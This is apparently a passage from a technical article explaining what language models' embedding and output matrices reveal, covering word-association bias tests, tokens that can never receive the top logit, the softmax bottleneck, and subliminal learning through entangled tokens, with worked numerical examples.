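Suppose that "John" and "Paul" have associations of 0.20 and 0.10 with careers, and "Amy" and "Lisa" have −0.10 and −0.20. The averages differ by 0.30 and the standard deviation of all four associations is 0.158, so the effect size d is 1.90, close to the maximum of 2. If all four associations were ten times smaller, d would not change. A large d therefore shows that the two sets of names are well separated relative to their overall spread, but not that the difference is large enough to change anything a model does.

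Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 for this comparison in GloVe vectors. The effect size was 1.41 for names common among white and Black Americans, paired with pleasant and unpleasant words.

### From associations to biased behaviour

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested whether such scores predict what a system does. They made English and Spanish word embeddings with different amounts of measured bias, either by changing the training text or by moving the vectors afterwards. They then trained systems that used these embeddings to detect hate speech or to work out which person a pronoun refers to. For each system, they compared the association score with the gap in performance between groups, such as sentences about men and sentences about women.

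"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" compares association scores for word embeddings with bias in the systems that use them. Across hundreds of trained models, it reports no reliable correlation that holds for all tasks and languages. A developer who reduces the association score therefore cannot count on a fairer system, and the paper advises researchers to measure bias in the application itself.

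The prediction about under-trained tokens works better because it assumes much less about F, the part of the model between the two tables. If a token never occurred in training, F was never trained on its vector, so one can expect errors without knowing anything about the layers' algorithm. The geometry still does not show what those errors will be, and nobody could have worked out from GPT-2's embeddings that GPT-3 would answer "distribute".

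Predicting biased behaviour from the embeddings assumes that the model's layers have learned to use the association in a particular way. The layers must preserve the difference between the names, the task must depend on that difference, and nothing else in the sentence or the training data may outweigh it. In the experiments by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, each system also learned from examples of its own task. Those examples could introduce bias that the embeddings lacked or teach the system to ignore bias that the embeddings contained.

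Later training creates the same problem in large language models. Instruction training left Gemma-2-2B's output matrix almost unchanged, so an association test on that matrix would give nearly the same score before and after, even if the training had greatly changed how the model answers questions about men and women.

Bai, Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). They tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in eight models trained to avoid expressing prejudice. They prompted the models to pair words with groups and, in a separate test, to make decisions about people, such as which of two candidates to recommend for a job. The models showed stereotypes in both tests. The word-pairing scores correlated with a measure based on embeddings, so embeddings may contain some information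 about a model's biases. But the word-pairing scores predicted the models' decisions better than the embedding measure did.

### Association tests as measures of text

Association tests are easier to defend as measures of the text that produced the vectors. Caliskan and colleagues calculated how strongly 50 occupations were associated with women in GloVe, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in employment statistics. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) compares vectors trained separately on text from different decades of the twentieth century. Changes in how strongly occupations were associated with women tracked changes in the proportion of women in those occupations, as recorded by the US census.

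These uses require no assumption about a model's layers, because plain word vectors have none, but the vectors must reflect how people use words. Levy and Goldberg's analysis of word2vec supports this assumption. It is less secure for the embedding matrix of a large language model, where weight tying, the optimiser and weight decay also shape the geometry. To measure stereotypes in a collection of text, it is usually better to train simple word vectors on that text than to test a language model's embeddings.

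## What the output matrix can prove by itself

Short input vectors can flag tokens that a model is likely to mishandle, but confirming the failures requires running the model. The output matrix U can sometimes prove, without a run, that a model cannot make a certain prediction. The layers affect the prediction only through one final vector h, and each logit is the dot product of h with a row of U, so the model cannot make a prediction that no h could produce.

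### A token that can never win

Suppose one token's output vector is a weighted average of other tokens' output vectors,

u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ,

where the weights are positive and sum to one. Taking the dot product of both sides with h gives

h · u₀ = a₁(h · u₁) + … + aₙ(h · uₙ).

The token's logit is therefore the same weighted average of the other tokens' logits. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the token can tie for the highest logit but never have it alone. Geometrically, the token's vector lies within the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

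In this example, D's vector is such an average:

| Token | Output vector | Weight in D's average | Logit for h = (−2, 1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.40 | −2 | 0.6% |
| B | (−1, 1) | 0.35 | 3 | 81.7% |
| C | (−1, −1) | 0.25 | 1 | 11.1% |
| D | (−0.2, 0.1) | | 0.5 | 6.7% |

D's logit is 0.40 × (−2) + 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. The final vector points exactly in D's direction, but D has only the third-highest logit.

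The result applies to greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its highest-scoring token. A model that samples from its probabilities would still produce D about 7% of the time here. D's probability can never exceed 50%, though, because another token is always at least as likely, and for these four vectors the maximum is 25.3%.

The proof also assumes that the output layer has no biases, which are fixed numbers added to the logits, one for each token. If D had a bias of 1 and the other tokens had a bias of 0, D would have the highest logit whenever h is close to zero, because all the dot products would be close to zero. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) defines the standard output layer without a bias.

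This property, unlike a cosine, does not depend on how the weights are written. If we multiply every output vector by the same invertible matrix, or add the same vector to each, D remains the same weighted average of A, B and C. The proof rules out only token D, and the model may still be able to write the same characters using other tokens.

### Searching real models

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey raised this problem for language models in *Stolen Probability* (2020). Their example is the phrase "the United States of America". If the vector for "America" lay inside the hull, a model could never give the word a high probability, even after "the United States of".

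Demeter and colleagues trained small models with 50 to 200 dimensions. Computing the hull exactly took too long above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate test. In a recurrent model with 100 dimensions, the 500 words inside the hull that reached the highest probabilities peaked at 0.018% on average, compared with 89.2% for the top 500 words outside it. A model based on counts of three-word sequences gave the words inside the hull much higher probabilities, so the training text does not explain the difference. But the test was tuned to flag at least 1,000 words in every model, so the counts do not show how common such words are. The effect also weakened as the number of dimensions grew.

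Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test that also allows for biases. Token t can win if some h satisfies

(uᵢ − uₜ) · h + (bᵢ − bₜ) < 0

for every other token i. These are linear inequalities, so a standard method called linear programming can either find such an h or prove that none exists. This is slow for large vocabularies, so the researchers tried a quicker search first. It starts with h = uₜ. If another token wins, the search reflects h across the plane where the two tokens tie, and repeats this up to 2,500 times. They used linear programming only for the tokens that the search could not settle.

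| Models | Number tested | Number with tokens that cannot win |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, including GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa | 7 | 0 |
| Helsinki translation models | 32 | 13 |
| Other translation models | 111 | 0 |

The 13 affected models had more than 400 such tokens between them, mostly single characters and garbled strings. Only two were recognisable word stems, and one of these, "erecti", came mostly from misspellings and rare medical terms. Grivas and colleagues therefore expect little effect on translation quality. They also found that 10,000 tokens with random vectors would be expected to include no such tokens when the vectors have more than about 30 dimensions, and GPT-2 small's vectors have 768.

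There is less evidence on later models. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more transformers and found no token that could never be the most probable prediction.

Two forum posts examined whether this problem explains glitch tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp* drew 3 million random directions and recorded which of GPT-J's tokens scored highest in each. Of 50,257 tokens, 510 never scored highest, including 85 of the 133 strange tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins listed. With random token vectors, every token scored highest at least 16 times.

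However, a token that never scores highest in random directions may still do so in others. The tokens that never scored highest included 72 of the first 93 in the vocabulary, which are single letters, digits and punctuation marks, and GPT-J routinely outputs such characters. The post also uses a formula for models that share one matrix for input and output, but GPT-J has a separate matrix for each. If the vectors came from the input matrix, the experiment does not show which tokens GPT-J can predict.

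*A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens* used linear programming on GPT-2 and reported several tokens that could never get the highest logit. Its author later added a notice that a bug changes the conclusions and that there are probably fewer such tokens than the post suggests. Grivas and colleagues' result is more reliable, because for every GPT-2 token their search found a vector that gives that token the highest logit.

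The post also describes "hard-to-speak" tokens, which lose when h points in the same direction as their output vector but may win when h points in another. Suppose two tokens have output vectors (3, 0) and (1, 1). If h is (1, 1), the second token loses 2 to 3, but if h is (0, 1), it wins 1 to 0. If a token never occurs in the training text, the layers are never trained to produce an h for which it wins.

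### A region for each token

U divides the space of possible final vectors into regions, one for each token that can have the highest logit. Without biases, each region is a wedge with its tip at the origin, because making h longer multiplies all logits by the same factor. In the four-token example, A's wedge is about 127 degrees wide, B's and C's are about 117 degrees each, and D has no wedge.

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, describe these regions as a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram. An ordinary Voronoi diagram assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. The Laguerre version first subtracts a weight from each squared distance, so a centre with a large weight can claim points that are closer to another centre. For a token with output vector u and bias b, the centre is u/2 and the weight is b + ‖u‖²/4. This works because

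‖h − u/2‖² − (b + ‖u‖²/4) = ‖h‖² − (h · u + b).

The term ‖h‖² is the same for every token, so the token with the smallest adjusted distance has the highest logit. For h = (−2, 1), the adjusted distances are 7 for A, 2 for B, 4 for C and 4.5 for D, so B again has the highest logit.

Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one of these regions, or several together. They also try to read hierarchies from U, such as the fact that dogs are animals. Without biases, their score for how far token j dominates token k simplifies to

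(uⱼ · uₖ − ‖uₖ‖²) / 2.

This score is positive exactly when j outscores k in k's own direction, which makes k hard for the model to output. The paper states a theorem that k's region then lies inside j's, but the proof checks only the centre of k's region. The vectors (3, 0) and (1, 1) are a counterexample. The first dominates the second with a score of 0.5, yet the second wins at (0, 1).

Their experiments do not depend on that theorem. They tested whether the score links a category word such as "animal" more strongly to its members than to random tokens. For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, accuracy was between 59% and 88% on four categories, compared with about 51% for a random baseline. An ordinary similarity measure might also pass this test, because the test does not check whether the score distinguishes "a dog is an animal" from "an animal is a dog".

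### The limit on the table of logits

GPT-2 small calculates 50,257 logits from a final vector of only 768 numbers. If we stack the final vectors for n texts in a matrix H, the table of all their logits is

L = H Uᵀ.

Every row of L is a weighted sum of the same 768 patterns, the columns of U. The rank of L, the number of linearly independent rows, therefore cannot exceed 768. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. *MultiHashFormer* (2026), following Yang and colleagues (2018), explains that no choice of layers can reproduce the true probabilities for all texts if those probabilities require a higher rank.

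Because of this limit, outsiders can estimate a model's width from its outputs. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) used the outputs of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to estimate that its final vectors have about 4,096 entries. The limit applies only to predictions of the next token. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) studies low rank over longer continuations, and that low rank does not follow from U.

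The limit always makes some rankings of the tokens impossible. Four tokens can be ranked in 24 ways, but Grivas and colleagues show that a model with two dimensions and no bias can produce only 12 of them. In the example, the impossible rankings are those with D first or last. If we moved D to (−2, 0), each of the four tokens could rank first, but 12 of the 24 rankings would still be impossible. Whether a token can rank first therefore depends on both the arrangement of the vectors and the number of dimensions.

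Some arrangements also rule out particular probabilities. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives the example of a parallelogram formed by "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". If their output vectors satisfy king − man = queen − woman, then after every text

p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man).

If the output vectors for "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" form an exact parallelogram, so that king − man = queen − woman, then the probabilities of "king" and "woman" must have the same product as those of "man" and "queen". The model therefore cannot give "king" and "woman" 49% each and "man" and "queen" 1% each, because the products would be 0.24 and 0.0001. In a trained model the parallelogram is only approximate, so the products are only approximately equal.

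U can also force the model to make the same prediction for two different sets of true probabilities. For a given text, the training loss depends on the true probabilities only through their average output vector. In the four-token example, suppose D is the correct next token 10% of the time. If we instead gave that 10% to A, B and C as 4, 3.5 and 2.5 percentage points, the average vector would stay the same, and so would the best possible h and the model's prediction. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) uses U to work out which tokens' probabilities may contain errors of this kind.

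In other respects, the limit is weaker than it may seem. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give any token a probability close to 100%, however large the vocabulary. One way is to space the output vectors evenly around a unit circle and point h at the desired token. With 50,257 tokens, h would need a length of about 640 million to make that token 150 times as likely as its nearest neighbours. The proof assumes U can be chosen freely, so it does not apply to the U of a particular trained model.

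In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) tested whether the rank limit explains why Pythia models do not match the next-token frequencies in their training text. Izzo took about 84,000 pieces of that text and fitted a table of logits directly to the frequencies, giving the table a rank of 2,560, the limit for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The table matched the frequencies far better than the largest Pythia model did, so the rank limit does not seem to be the main cause of the mismatch on these texts. But the table had its own freely chosen output vectors and had to fit only these texts, whereas a Pythia model makes about 300 billion predictions during training.

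### Entangled tokens

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. For example, a "teacher" model told to like owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists also comes to favour owls. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus et al., 2025) suggests that tokens such as "owl" and "087" are entangled. A model has many more tokens than dimensions, so some output vectors must overlap, and raising the probability of one entangled token may also raise the other's.

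Part of this follows from U, since adding s·uₐ to h changes the logit of token b by s (uₐ · u_b). Suppose h is zero in the four-token example, so that each token has a probability of 25%. Adding twice B's vector raises B's logit by 4 and D's by 0.6, leaves C's unchanged and lowers A's by 2. D becomes more likely relative to A and C, but its probability falls to 3% because B's logit rises much more. The layers could instead add (1, 2) to h, which would raise B's logit by 1 and leave D's unchanged. U determines how a change in h affects the logits, but not which change the layers make.

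The rest of the evidence required running models. Zur and colleagues told Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct to like owls, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the numbers with the highest probabilities. They then reversed the process by telling the model that it loved the number 23, which raised the probability of "cat" as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. The method worked for 12 of 18 animals.

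These experiments do not show that the output matrix is responsible. Commenting on the forum version of *It's Owl in the Numbers*, one reader noted that the researchers had not measured whether the vectors for "owl" and "087" were similar. Another pointed out that random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a shortage of dimensions need not cause much overlap. In the reversed experiment, the number is also part of the input, so its effect passes through E and all the layers before reaching U.

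Later studies disagree about how much entanglement matters. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* finds that subliminal learning does not require entanglement and depends on a few places where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the effect as noisy and highly dependent on context.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) provides more direct evidence that U can play a part. Student models acquired a preference for a name even when the training loss excluded its token. The transfer almost disappeared when Madl made the name's output vector perpendicular to those of similar tokens, but not after random changes of the same size. Similar output vectors can therefore help carry a preference, but showing this required interventions on running models.

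### Which final vectors the model produces

U determines which token scores highest at each point in the final space, but not which points the layers output. If F returned (−2, 1) for every text, the model in the example would always predict B, even though there are also regions where A or C scores highest.

The final normalisation further restricts the final vectors. In GPT-2, it gives every vector the same length before applying the gains and offset, so all final vectors lie on a stretched sphere that may miss some regions. A test based on U alone is therefore conclusive only when it rules a token out.

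Every token in GPT-2's vocabulary can receive the highest logit for some final vector, yet GPT-2 small failed to repeat most of the glitch tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins tested. In those cases, the layers evidently did not produce such a vector.

Godey and Artzi found a similar gap in an artificial language where every text repeats a single token. Suitable weights exist for any vocabulary size, but a transformer with 576 dimensions failed to learn the language properly with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, at every learning rate they tried. They attribute this failure to the output matrix's role in training. The prediction error has one number for each token, but U passes only 576 numbers back to the layers. In several families of real models, they found that this step removes 95 to 99% of the error signal's size. But much of the removed signal corresponds to changes in the logits that no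 change in h could produce.

Once a researcher has run the model to get h, U can also show how secure a prediction is. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) proposes measuring how far h can move before the top prediction changes significantly. In the four-token example, B stays ahead as long as h moves less than 1 unit from (−2, 1), because the nearest boundary is the one between B and C. At (−2, 0.1), B would still be the top prediction, but a shift of just over 0.1 could change that.
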